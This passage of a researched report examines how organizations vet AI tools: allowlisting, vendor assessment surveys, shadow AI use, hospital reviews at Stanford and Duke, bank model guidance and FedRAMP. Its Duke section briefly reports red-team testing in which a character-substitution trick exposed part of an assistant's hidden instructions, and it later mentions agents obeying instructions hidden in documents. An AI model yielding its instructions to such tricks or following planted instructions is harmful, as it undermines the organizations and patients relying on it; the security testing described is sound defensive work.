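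They strongly recommend allowlisting for high-risk machines, where security matters more than letting people run what they like. For centrally managed office computers, they advise a risk assessment first, to check whether the added security outweighs the disruption to work. They consider allowlisting generally infeasible on standalone computers, such as those in homes or small offices, because nobody manages the machines centrally.

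Allowlisting is easiest on computers that always do the same thing. Their examples include a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and security software, and a laptop that arrives with every approved program installed and whose user has no administrator rights. By the same reasoning, a list of individual programs is poorly suited to a developer's computer on which an AI agent writes and runs new scripts all day.

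Sedgewick and colleagues expect organizations to need dedicated staff to maintain the allowlist, much as they do for antivirus or intrusion detection. An organization that has such staff and an operating system with built-in allowlisting should generally use it, at least in audit mode. In that mode the software blocks nothing, but it can still keep an inventory of what is installed and, after an attack, search other machines for the same malicious files. A product may be unsuitable if administrators have to turn it off to install security updates.

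They also argue that an expensive allowlist can save money in the long run if it prevents incidents that would have cost more to clean up. This is plausible, but they give no figures. DSD's ratings allow a rough comparison between measures. The table shows a selection from the 2012 list.

| Measure | Rank of 35 | User resistance | Upfront cost | Maintenance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of applications | 1 | Medium | High | Medium |
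| Patching applications | 2 | Low | High | High |
| Allowlist of email attachment types | 14 | High | High | Medium |
| Allowlist of all web domains | 16 | High | High | Medium |
| Antivirus software | 25 | Low | Low | Low |
| Blocklist of known malicious domains and addresses | 34 | Low | Low | High |

DSD rated the blocklist of web domains as cheaper to set up than the allowlist but more expensive to maintain, presumably because attackers keep registering new domains. It also expected people to object more to an allowlist of websites than to one of programs. That may matter for hosted AI tools, since staff reach many of them through a web address, and restricting those tools means controlling which addresses staff can open.

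The ratings cover staff, equipment and technical complexity, but as grades rather than sums of money or hours of work. They describe what an organization should expect when it adopts a measure, and the lists don't include how many organizations later abandoned one. ASD's surveys don't show this either, because an organization that abandoned its allowlist would look the same as one that never had one.

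DSD's advice on introducing an allowlist gives some idea of what goes wrong. DSD recommends a period in audit mode, after which administrators extend the allowlist in phases instead of imposing it on everyone at once. It warns against adding a hash for every new file, including files that aren't programs, because the list may become so large that people have to wait to log in. It suggests starting with senior executives and their assistants, who are likely targets and usually need only a few programs. DSD also expects that executives who learn that the allowlist saved them from a malicious attachment are likely to support extending it to everyone else.

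### Comparing similar organizations

To find out how much allowlisting helps, researchers would have to compare organizations that use it with otherwise similar ones that don't. Few studies of any security control make this comparison. Woods and Seymour found no randomized trials, and most of the studies they reviewed could show only a correlation between a control and better outcomes.

Differences in organizations' size can hide the effect of their security. In a study of companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. A comparison of allowlisting at a large bank and a small charity would therefore mostly reflect other differences between the two, such as size.

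Differences in how well organizations are run can also distort comparisons between them. Woods and Seymour cite a study of victims of ransomware, software that locks an organization's files until it pays. Of the victims that used multi-factor authentication, 69% paid, compared with 81% of the others. Requiring a second proof of identity at login has no obvious way of helping an organization recover locked files, so the likely explanation is that organizations that use it are also better prepared in other ways. This is probably true of organizations that use allowlisting too, since it takes more effort than most controls, so a simple comparison would probably make allowlisting look more effective than it is.

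The error can also make allowlisting look less effective than it is. Financial companies invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more. If the organizations most at risk adopt allowlisting first, as Sedgewick and colleagues recommend, it could appear to do nothing or even to cause incidents.

ASD is unusually well placed to provide better evidence because it collects both maturity ratings and incident reports from the same government bodies. In the 2024–25 financial year, it responded to 408 incidents that they reported. But its published figures do not break these down by maturity level, and it keeps individual results anonymous to avoid helping attackers. Reporting is also incomplete, as only 35% of the organizations surveyed said they report at least half of their incidents to ASD. An organization that monitors its network closely and reports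 everything might therefore look less secure than one that detects few of its incidents.

An organization that plans to introduce an allowlist one department at a time could run a fairer test with little extra effort by choosing the order at random and comparing departments that already have the allowlist with those still waiting. It would have to set aside DSD's advice to begin with executives, since they attract more attacks than other staff and use fewer programs. It would also need many departments, or many organizations working together, because serious intrusions are rare enough that a single organization might see none during the trial. Blocked programs and requests for help are much more common, so even a small trial could measure how much the allowlist interrupts work.

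## Surveys of vendor risk assessment and of unapproved AI use

Most of the evidence on vendor risk assessment comes from surveys of the people who do it. They know how long assessments take and how many suppliers they assess, but they are less able to judge whether the assessments prevent breaches, because they can't see what would have happened without them. Surveys of other employees give some idea of how many people use AI tools that were never assessed.

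### How long assessments take and what they cover

The most detailed recent survey is ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Third parties are the outside companies that an organization relies on. ProcessUnity sells software for assessing vendors and recommends more automation, so it benefits from findings that the work is slow and manual. Ponemon got 1,465 usable replies from a list of 45,675 people, or about 3%, and people with serious vendor problems may have been more likely to answer.

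| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff time for one assessment | Over 40 hours at 63% of organizations, including over 160 hours at 28% |
| Time from start to finish | Four months or more at 60% of organizations, and at 64% of large ones |
| Coverage | 36% of third parties on average |
| Vendors that never answer the questionnaire | 27% on average |
| Repairs before the vendor starts work | 16% of organizations finish at least 90% of them, and 18% finish none |

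These times are much longer than the 7 to 10 days that Trinity College quotes for its own reviews, although 21% of organizations finish in under 30 days. Much of the delay comes from waiting for vendors. At 60% of organizations, vendors typically take four months or more to return the questionnaire, and hiring more reviewers would not make them answer sooner. Among the 40% of organizations with a backlog, incomplete answers and missing answers are slightly more common explanations than a lack of staff, money or technology.

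Respondents thought on average that organizations should assess 38% of their third parties, only slightly more than the 36% they were assessing. A caterer may not need a security review, so choosing the right vendors to assess matters more than assessing a large share of them. Only 52% of organizations have a process that uses a vendor's basic level of risk to decide how often to assess it, and about half of those also adapt the questionnaire to that risk.

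Only 18% of organizations assess AI in their vendor reviews, with 26% doing so in North America and 12% in the Asia-Pacific region. At the rest, a vendor could pass without anyone asking which model its product uses or what data the model can read. Most organizations (58%) never assess their vendors' subcontractors, which would include the AI company whose model a vendor has built into its product. And 45% receive updates on a vendor's security once a year or never, although the provider of a hosted model can change it on any day.

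Because the rate of repairs is low, approval does not mean that a vendor has fixed the problems found in its assessment. Organizations that let a vendor start before it has fixed them most often blame a shortage of staff time (66%), and 46% say they needed the vendor immediately. ProcessUnity points out that a customer loses most of its bargaining power once it signs the contract. If an administrator then copies the approved vendors into an allowlist, the list will not show that half of a vendor's repairs are outstanding.

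Some of the survey's numbers should be read with caution. The average organization has about nine full-time staff for this work and assesses about 950 third parties. At 40 hours per assessment, that would take the staff more than two years. ProcessUnity's tables give an average repair time of 5.8 months, but Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026), a summary of the same survey, gives 6 days. Months must be the correct unit, since 56% of respondents chose four months or longer.

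### Whether frequent breaches mean that assessment fails

In ProcessUnity's survey, 86% of organizations reported "data breaches or security incidents" through a third party in the past year. ProcessUnity puts the figure at 90%, with an average of 12 each, but it includes the 4% who were unsure and describes them all as breaches. ProcessUnity concludes that existing programs are not yet producing a lasting reduction in risk, despite the effort put into them.

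Even the corrected figure can't show that assessment fails, because the survey has no comparison group, such as similar organizations that don't assess vendors. Respondents also weren't asked whether the vendors behind the incidents had been assessed. Organizations leave 64% of their third parties unassessed on average, so most of the incidents could have come from unassessed vendors.

An organization with many third parties is also very likely to have at least one incident, even if its assessments work well. The average organization has 2,643 third parties. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident in a given year, independently of the others, the organization would have a 93% chance of at least one. If assessment had cut the average from 24 incidents to 12, that would be a large benefit, but nearly every organization would still report at least one.

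In ProcessUnity's survey, 66% of organizations with more than 10,000 employees rate their assessments as effective at reducing the likelihood of a breach, compared with 40% of smaller organizations. But 89% of the larger organizations and 92% of the smaller ones had a third-party breach if unsure respondents are included, and 83% and 89% did if they are excluded. ProcessUnity takes this as a sign that greater confidence isn't associated with fewer incidents.

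Only 49% of organizations measure the effectiveness of their assessments, and the most common measure is an increase in the number completed. A security team could complete more assessments without preventing any incidents, which is a reason not to accept its confidence as evidence that its reviews work.

The survey does not show that the large organizations are wrong. They usually have more suppliers and attract more attackers, so if their reviews did nothing, we might expect them to have noticeably more breaches than small organizations. The similar number of breaches could mean that their reviews work better. They may also notice more of their incidents. The survey can't separate these explanations.

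In ProcessUnity's appendix, the answers for smaller organizations are identical to those for the Asia-Pacific region on about twenty questions, including the one on breaches, so the comparison may not be between large and small organizations. One table shows 31% of the organizations with "less than 10,000" employees as having more than 10,000. The effectiveness ratings do not match the regional figures, so the 40% may describe small organizations while the 92% describes Asia-Pacific ones. The same problem affects the 64% of large organizations that take four months or more, so the overall figure of 60% is safer to use.

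### What earlier and official surveys add

An older survey, RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020), asked 154 people who manage vendor risk whether they believe what vendors tell them. About two-thirds of them worked in financial services. RiskRecon sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires, and it recruited many of the respondents at its own workshops.

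Questionnaires were the most common method, used by 84%. In 81% of programs, at least three-quarters of vendors passed the questionnaire with no exceptions. Only 34% of respondents believed vendors' answers, and only 14% were highly confident that vendors met the requirements. If the reviewers' doubts are justified, questionnaires flag few of the insecure vendors. Nobody checked which vendors were insecure, so the survey doesn't show what share of them questionnaires flag.

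Only 9% of respondents to the 2020 survey reported a breach through a vendor in the previous few years (three according to the text, two according to a caption). Another 30% preferred not to say. Even if all of them had suffered a breach, the total would be 39% over two or three years, compared with 86% in a single year in the 2026 survey. Attacks through suppliers may well have become more common, but the 2020 survey asked about breaches, while the 2026 survey also counted security incidents. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often vendors cause serious harm.

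RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute also found that whether respondents felt they had enough staff depended on how many vendors per reviewer could do critical damage, and had no relation to the total number of vendors per reviewer. Teams that said they always had enough staff averaged 5.6 such high-risk vendors per person, while teams that said they never did averaged 32.9. Ranking vendors by risk is therefore probably worth the effort if the ranking is accurate. Accurate ranking could be harder with AI agents, because a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can reach.

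The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency with no commercial interest in the results, surveyed 180 Australian government bodies in 2025. It found that 70% assessed the risks from their suppliers of applications, IT equipment and services, down from 74% in 2024. The drop amounts to about seven bodies, so it may not be a real trend. The figures are self-reported, and they don't show how many suppliers each body assessed or whether it rejected any.

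### Whether questionnaires, certificates and ratings predict breaches

The better evidence comes from studies that compare a check's result with what happened to the organization. Such studies exist for all three main materials that reviewers use, but they are uneven.

Questionnaire answers do carry some information. Besides the Marsh McLennan data on insurance claims, Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* covers a study that compared companies' self-reported defences with their self-reported attacks. Adopting six simple controls, including strong passwords and up-to-date software, was associated with a fall in the share of victims from 80% to 42%.

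Studies based on insurance forms might overstate how much a customer can learn from a vendor's answers. A vendor wants the sale, so it has an obvious reason to give the answer that passes. A company applying for insurance also has a reason to look good, but it could lose its cover if it lies. A study of the forms that vendors send to customers would have to follow those vendors and record which of them later had breaches.

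Evidence on audit certificates is more indirect. Liu (2020), in *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?*, studied financial audits, in which auditors test some of a company's computer controls, such as who can change its records. Companies that choose better auditors are probably also more careful in general, so Liu used two events that changed audit quality without the client choosing it. After the US regulator inspected an audit firm for the first time, the firm's clients became less likely to have a breach than clients of firms not yet inspected. Breaches also fell among an auditor's other clients after an audit failure at one client.

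Liu also interviewed 36 people, most of them auditors, and surveyed others in the industry. Among the auditors surveyed, 77% thought these tests help protect personal data as well as financial records. The effect on breaches was larger at companies with stronger internal controls, which suggests an audit helps most where the company acts on it.

This makes it plausible that a careful outside audit improves security, but a financial audit is different from a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and there seems to be little published evidence on whether companies that hold those have fewer breaches. Liu's results also suggest a problem with checking only that a vendor has a certificate. If the benefit depends on the auditor's quality, two vendors with the same certificate could differ greatly in security.

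External security ratings have been tested the most. A ratings company scans an organization's internet-connected computers for problems such as outdated software or infections, then combines the findings into a score. Bitsight, one of the first such companies, scores organizations from 250 to 900, with higher scores being better.

*From the Server Room to the Board Room*, Bitsight's analysis of 27,458 companies, found that those it rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those it rated 700 or above. Bitsight was testing its own product and compared the two ends of the scale, where any difference would be easiest to find. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) studied how Bitsight's measurements of nearly 37,000 organizations related to botnet infections. Jacobs, however, worked at Bitsight.

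The most independent test is by two academics, Choi and Johnson (2021), who used Bitsight's ratings of American hospitals in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*. They matched 257 hospitals that had reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 others of similar size, ownership and finances. Bitsight lowers a rating after a breach, which could make ratings look predictive when they only reflect past breaches, so the researchers used only ratings from before the breach. They also adjusted for lasting differences between hospitals.

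Each additional rating point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so a hospital rated 100 points higher had about 45% lower odds. But the estimates were imprecise, and the predicted risk was clearly above zero only for ratings of 400 or below, well under the average hospital's rating of 630.

Choi and Johnson put the yearly probability of a breach for those low-rated hospitals at 38% to 49%, while their abstract gives 14% to 33%. Both ranges are much too high for an ordinary hospital, because nearly half of the sample was chosen for having been breached. The roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from had 257 breaches over about six years, which is closer to 1% a year. When the risk is that low, a rating that halves it can help a reviewer decide which of 500 vendors to examine first, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular one.

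Insurance data support this too. In one analysis described in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Bitsight's overall rating predicted claims better than any single measurement used to calculate it. Woods and Seymour also warn that a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product doesn't work, so the published tests may overstate how well these products work.

Ratings cover only part of what a reviewer needs to know. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) describes them as an approximate signal that misses much of what goes on inside a company. Many hospital breaches, for example, came from lost devices or from staff looking at records without permission, which a scan of the hospital's web servers would not detect directly. Ratings companies also lack scan data for many small and medium-sized firms. Sarabi, Karir and Liu, one of whom works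 for a risk analytics company, tried to fill that gap in *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) by predicting breaches from the technologies visible on a company's website. They found a strong relationship between the two.

None of these studies tested AI products. A rating might show that the company hosting a model neglects its servers, but not how well the model resists prompt injection. A tool server run by a volunteer has no questionnaires or audits, and it may also have no company network to scan.

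### How many people use AI without approval

Employees can also avoid the review. AI that people use at work outside their employer's approval process is usually called "shadow AI". *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents software for finding unapproved agents on company computers, brings together several surveys of its use.

The largest is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). KPMG sells advice on AI, but university researchers led the study. It included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, of whom 58% said they intentionally use AI at work and a third use it weekly or daily, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives the figures that bear on approval:

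| What employees reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Using free public AI tools | 70% |
| Using AI tools that their employer provides | 42% |
| Using AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% |
| Avoiding revealing that they had used AI | 61% |

None of these figures is exactly the share of people who use unapproved tools. The 70% figure is too broad, because some employers allow free chatbots. The 44% figure is closer, but it could include people who used an approved tool for something forbidden, such as pasting in confidential data. People who hide their AI use aren't necessarily breaking a rule either, since some may worry that colleagues will think less of their work.

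Only 40% of respondents said their workplace has a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of the same survey. The other workplaces have neither approved nor forbidden the tools, so they allow everything by default, even if nobody chose that approach.

The figure was higher in a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn. Of the office workers surveyed, 75% used AI at work, and 78% of those users brought their own tools, which comes to about 58% of everyone surveyed. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits if they worry about the tools their staff bring in. Here too, bringing a tool doesn't necessarily break an employer's rules.

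These numbers are already old, with the Melbourne results dating from 2024, when AI at work mostly meant a chatbot. Connecting an unapproved agent to a mailbox may expose much more than pasting a document into an unapproved chatbot, because the agent may be able to read everything in the mailbox and send messages. More recent and comparable surveys of unapproved agents would be much more useful for the decisions organizations face now.

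*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which reviews industry reports, concludes that unapproved AI applications often stay in use for long periods. It also notes that staff can reach AI through personal accounts or through features in software their employer already uses. The second route bypasses an allowlist because a vendor can add an assistant to approved software without the employer making a new decision, much as a new tool can be added to an approved server.

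Evidence that unapproved AI use leads to harm is weaker. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, as reported in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that one organization in five had a breach due to shadow AI. Breaches cost organizations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average, but those organizations may have had looser security in general, so the AI may not have caused the extra cost. Only 37% of organizations had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use, and the others would have had trouble knowing whether unapproved use caused a breach.

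Self-reports are enough to establish that unapproved use is common. If anything, people under-report breaking rules, especially when they are hiding it from their employer. However, vague questions can inflate the numbers by including people whose employers would not have minded. These surveys can't establish how much confidential data left the organization or whether the tools were unsafe. Network records could provide some of that information, but not for people who use a private phone.

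### Reasons, bans and slow approval

Strict rules may reduce unapproved AI use or merely hide it. The most direct evidence is a small interview study, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), of software professionals who are blind or have low vision. Eight of them worked for companies that did not allow generative AI, and five of the eight said they used it secretly. Three ran it on their own laptops instead of their work computers.

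The participants who broke the rule had practical reasons. One expected that following it would mean being slower and less productive than colleagues. Another tried to work without AI but could not search through windows for a chat message in a meeting while everybody waited. A participant who sometimes has other employees reporting to them had "turned a blind eye" to AI use that seemed responsible and improved people's work. An official ban may therefore be weaker in practice than it looks, because the people expected to enforce it don't always agree with it.

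A sample of eight people is too small to estimate a general rate, and AI may help these eight more than it helps most of their colleagues. But the study does show why a ban can be unfair as well as ineffective, since it is hardest on people who rely on AI to do things that others can do without it.

The same study found a different problem at companies that permitted only models they had checked. One participant, who benefited a lot from AI, kept the description of the work "quite generic" because more detail might have led to restrictions. Case-by-case review depends on applicants explaining what they want to do. If applicants expect an honest explanation to hurt their chances, reviewers may approve something quite different from what the applicants go on to use.

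We can learn little about bans from the larger surveys, because the figures above don't separate employees by their employer's rules. Even if they did, a link between bans and risky use wouldn't show that bans encourage it, because companies may impose bans in response to risky use. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, so a survey soon afterwards might have recorded both the ban and the earlier risky use.

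Slow approval could have the same effect as a ban. An employee with a deadline this week can't wait four months for an assessment, but can open a free chatbot in a minute. However, ProcessUnity's figures cover vendors of every kind, and the company did not ask the employees who wanted the product what they did while they waited. An organization could check its own records to see how often people start using a tool while their request for it is pending. If that happens much more often with slow requests than with quick ones of the same kind, faster reviews would probably reduce unapproved use.

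A ban still reduces some risk when employees move their AI use to personal laptops. An agent on a personal laptop normally can't reach the employer's internal systems, so it can do less damage to them than one on a work computer. But employees can still forward or retype confidential material, and the employer then has no record of what they shared or with which tool.

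## Published reviews of AI systems in hospitals, banks and governments

The surveys of vendor assessment cover suppliers of every kind, and few of the organizations surveyed look at AI. Some hospitals review AI systems one at a time, and a few have published what they examine, how long each review takes and what they decide. US banks have had official guidance on reviewing mathematical models since 2011. The US government has a program that lets many agencies share one security review of a cloud service.

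### Stanford's assessments

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, reviews AI systems with a procedure called FURM, short for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. In the first, reviewers ask whether the hospital should use the system. They define the problem, simulate how much good the model would do given the staff available to act on its output, project the costs and look for ethical problems. The second stage covers how to install the system and who will be responsible for it. The third produces a plan for testing and monitoring. Testing can begin with a "silent deployment", in which the model runs on real patients' data but no clinician sees the output.

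For Stanford HEAL-AI's reviews, a coordinator brings together clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists, administrators and whoever proposed the system. The group says it interviews 8 to 10 people per tool, including patients, for the ethics part alone.

Two of the first six systems reviewed under FURM went ahead. One screens patients for peripheral arterial disease, and the other helps with documentation and billing codes. Callahan and colleagues give mostly financial reasons for holding others back. A tool for spotting heart attacks would have affected only about 150 patients a year, which made it expensive for its benefit. A tool for keeping cancer patients out of the emergency department required new full-time nurses, and a sepsis tool would have needed outside funding. The billing tool advanced even though the ethics team had warned that it could raise patients'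 costs. FURM is therefore at least as much a way of choosing worthwhile projects as a safety check, and the systems it turned down were not necessarily dangerous.

The team had enough staff to complete one assessment a month, counting each stage as an assessment. Callahan and colleagues plan the workload with Little's law, which states that the average number of items in progress equals the rate of completion multiplied by the average time each one takes. They expect to have two assessments in progress at once, so each should take about two months. A system that goes through all three stages uses three of the year's twelve assessments, so the team can fully assess about four systems a year, in line with its goal of three to five deployments.

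Large hospital groups have far more AI tools than that. CommonSpirit tracks 260 active ones on its governance dashboard, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A team with Stanford's capacity would need almost 22 years to put that many through the first stage alone.

Hospitals give some tools a lighter review or none. Callahan and colleagues wrote that every proposed AI system needed Stanford's FURM assessment, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* describes a sorting step that exempts tools such as transcription for Zoom meetings. When Stanford wanted to try GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages, the team did only the ethics part of the assessment so that a pilot could start. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, the governance committee covered 26 AI models in its first year, according to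 the Scottsdale Institute's *Responsible AI Governance in Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center* (2025). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology* (2025) describes the centre's "Express Pass" for select models.

Sorting works only for tools that someone submits. According to an article in Digital Health Insights, intake committees see the clinical AI tool that "arrives through the front door", while other AI comes inside products that nobody thinks to govern. Approved tools can also bring unbudgeted work. One health system's radiology tools, which move urgent scans up the queue, needed training for doctors and new compliance procedures whose costs were missing from the business case.

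### Duke's staged approval

The fullest recent account is *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Duke University Health System approved Scout, a tool that searches a patient's medical record and answers questions with citations. Yeh, Gao and colleagues work at the health system's innovation institute, which built and runs Scout.

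Duke's security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026. Its testers tried to get data about one patient while working in another's record, and failed. They also found four things to fix:

- The early standalone version relied on the main records system to decide which patients a user could see.
- An unusual character-substitution trick revealed more of Scout's built-in instructions than its developers intended.
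- One access group had grown past 500 people, too many for the existing method of periodic review.
- Nobody outside the team could independently verify the audit logs.

The developers resolved all four. The security office approved Scout on April 3, and the compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms followed on April 27. People were able to use Scout during the review because Duke had already given 213 experienced collaborators access under a research protocol that required consent and training. More joined while the review was under way. Such access might reduce the temptation to use unapproved tools, but it also exposes real patients' records to a system still under review.

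Approving Scout did not settle what people would ask it to do. Over 11 months, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with 46,485 different prompts. No committee could read that many prompts, so Duke focuses on those that users save for reuse, and asks for more evidence as more people use them.

| Users of the saved task | Evidence Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One | Nothing beyond the approval of Scout itself, but the user checks every output |
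| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least 5 patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 scored runs that also cover safety, teaching material, and results sent to the institute |
| Everyone eligible | Health-system approval, with continuing automated fact-checks and audits |

By August 2026, users had saved 752 tasks, two of which had completed health-system approval. The other 750 stayed with individuals or small groups, and none of them had been refused. Saved tasks made up 19% of use. In another 26.5% of use, people reused the same prompt on different patients without saving it, so the staged requirements did not apply.

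Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. A simple calculation suggests that the second threshold is weak. With five cases, a success rate above 85% requires all five to succeed. If the cases are independent, a task that goes wrong for one patient in ten would still pass 59% of the time. Thirty runs would reveal at least one such failure about 96% of the time. A fault that occurs once in a hundred runs would still have a 74% chance of not appearing in thirty runs.

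### Model risk management in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and look for money laundering. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026 three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the same basic parts.

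A bank first keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The inventory is an allowlist only if the bank also blocks models that are missing from it. Reviewers then validate each model, normally before first use. They examine its design and assumptions, then compare its output with what actually happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. Reviewers need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to force a change. If the bank urgently needs an unvalidated model, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely until it is validated.

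Approval covers a purpose as well as a model, so a bank that wants to use a model for something new should analyse that use and its limits. It should also keep monitoring performance, since customers and markets change. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval and lets the frequency depend on the model. Reviewers should also consider models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

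This process is more demanding than the vendor questionnaires described earlier, and it also applies to models a bank buys. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may not hand over its code or data, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and compare its results with real outcomes. If a model predicts missed loan payments, the bank can wait to see who pays. An agent that answers emails, searches files and updates records makes no single prediction to check, so the bank would first have to define a good outcome for each kind of task.

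A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. The OCC, another of the three regulators, repeats the exclusion in its announcement. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. For now, banks have detailed federal guidance on reviewing credit models but none of comparable detail for agents that might act on customers' accounts.

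The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It contains no figures on how long validation takes or how many models banks reject, so it shows what regulators consider good practice but not how well that practice works.

### FedRAMP and shared review

Organizations could each do less work by sharing one careful review. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has applied this idea to cloud services since 2011. A supplier goes through one security authorization that federal agencies can reuse, though each agency still decides whether the service suits its own data.

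FedRAMP's central office was a bottleneck for years. FedRAMP authorized 49 services in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk (2025). *FedRAMP AI Prioritization*, a page from Knox Systems, which sells FedRAMP services, puts the average authorization time that year at 289 days, up from 223 the year before, and the backlog at about 90 services. Clearing that backlog at the 2024 rate would take nearly two years.

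FedRAMP authorizations then rose sharply. By July 2025 the program had made 114 in the fiscal year and four more through a pilot of a new process called 20x, according to the General Services Administration, which runs it (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP (2025) gives a total of 118, which probably combines the two. *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (Nextgov, 2025) reports GSA's estimate that an authorization now took about five weeks, down from an average of over a year in 2024. That 2024 average is longer than Knox Systems' 289 days, perhaps because the two figures are measured from different starting points.

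The new process can't explain most of the increase, since it accounted for only four authorizations by July. Clearing old cases probably explains more. Suppliers had submitted 69 packages under the traditional process that year, so if each authorization needed one package, at least 45 of the 114 came from earlier submissions. Each old case can be cleared only once, and the 69 new submissions barely exceeded the previous record of 67.

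The increase is more surprising given the cuts at FedRAMP. Its annual budget of $22 million was halved in January 2025 and its staff fell from 80 to 28, according to the Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Its director, Pete Waterman, expected the staff shortage to affect what the office could deliver. At the old budget, 49 authorizations a year would cost about $450,000 each. This is a rough estimate, because the office also does other work, and it excludes what suppliers and agencies spend.

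FedRAMP 20x aims to replace periodic audits with automated evidence that suppliers keep up to date. The first phase of the pilot received 26 complete packages and produced 13 authorizations by the end of September 2025, according to Knox Systems. The second phase, for services that hold more sensitive data, opened on November 18 and received 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). The first authorizations came on March 6, more than 15 weeks after the phase opened, although suppliers spent some of that time preparing. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that new rules in 2026 then opened 20x widely.

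In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would give priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a product had to be in demand within the government, be available through GSA's main purchasing programme and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. The second phase of the pilot was open to these products but closed to most others. If the number of reviewers stays the same, giving priority to these products means that others wait longer.

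FedRAMP shows that sharing a review saves work once a service has passed, because the second agency doesn't have to start again. Sharing helps a new service much less, because it has to wait for the same small office as every other service. If the assessors miss a flaw, it can reach every agency that relies on their review. No central reviewer has seen the mailboxes, files and tools that each agency connects to an agent.

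### What a reviewer can learn about an agent

Most buyers can't inspect an agent's model, so they must rely largely on what its developer discloses. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, including eight about safety and evaluation.

No information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests. Other developers may publish tests of the underlying model, but these can miss problems that arise from an agent's tools, memory and planning.

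The gaps were largest for enterprise agents, the products that organizations are most likely to buy. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on these agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Certificates were easier to find, and only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standards. HubSpot's Breeze agents are typical. The company has a SOC 2 report and says an outside firm tried to break into the product, but it publishes neither the method nor the results.

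A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing, because Staufer and colleagues used only public material. They did not test the agents themselves. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some developers may have published more since, and a large customer could probably get more under a confidentiality agreement. A small customer, or one considering a free tool, might get no answer.

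Asking better questions can help if the buyer can check the answers. Stanford's ethics team has published a set of questions about AI that it uses in interviews with developers, clinicians and patients. A buyer could send most of them to a vendor, although they are not a standard vendor form. The table pairs some of them with checks a buyer could make.

| Question, shortened from Callahan and colleagues | What the buyer could check |
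|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the model for safety in a similar setting? | Read the full test report, then run the model silently on the buyer's own cases |
| Does it work less well for some groups of patients? | Compare its errors across groups in the silent run |
| Can someone audit its methods? | Pick one output and try to trace it to its sources |
| Can staff switch it off? | Switch it off during the trial |
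| Who is responsible if it fails? | Read the contract |
| Could sharing patients' data with the developer harm them? | Check what data leaves the network, though not what the developer does with it later |

A vendor's most useful answers are the ones a buyer can test without the vendor's help. In a hospital survey covered by Advisory Board (2025), 80% of respondents said vendors' claims about AI were hard to verify without formal governance. Stanford's questions predate most agents and don't cover which tools the system can use, whether it obeys instructions hidden in a document, or which actions need a person's consent. A buyer might cover some of this as Duke's testers do, by trying to make the system misbehave before staff depend on it. A silent run could work for agents too, if staff compare the agent's proposed actions with what they would have done and none of the proposals are carried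 out.

### Defects found and harm prevented

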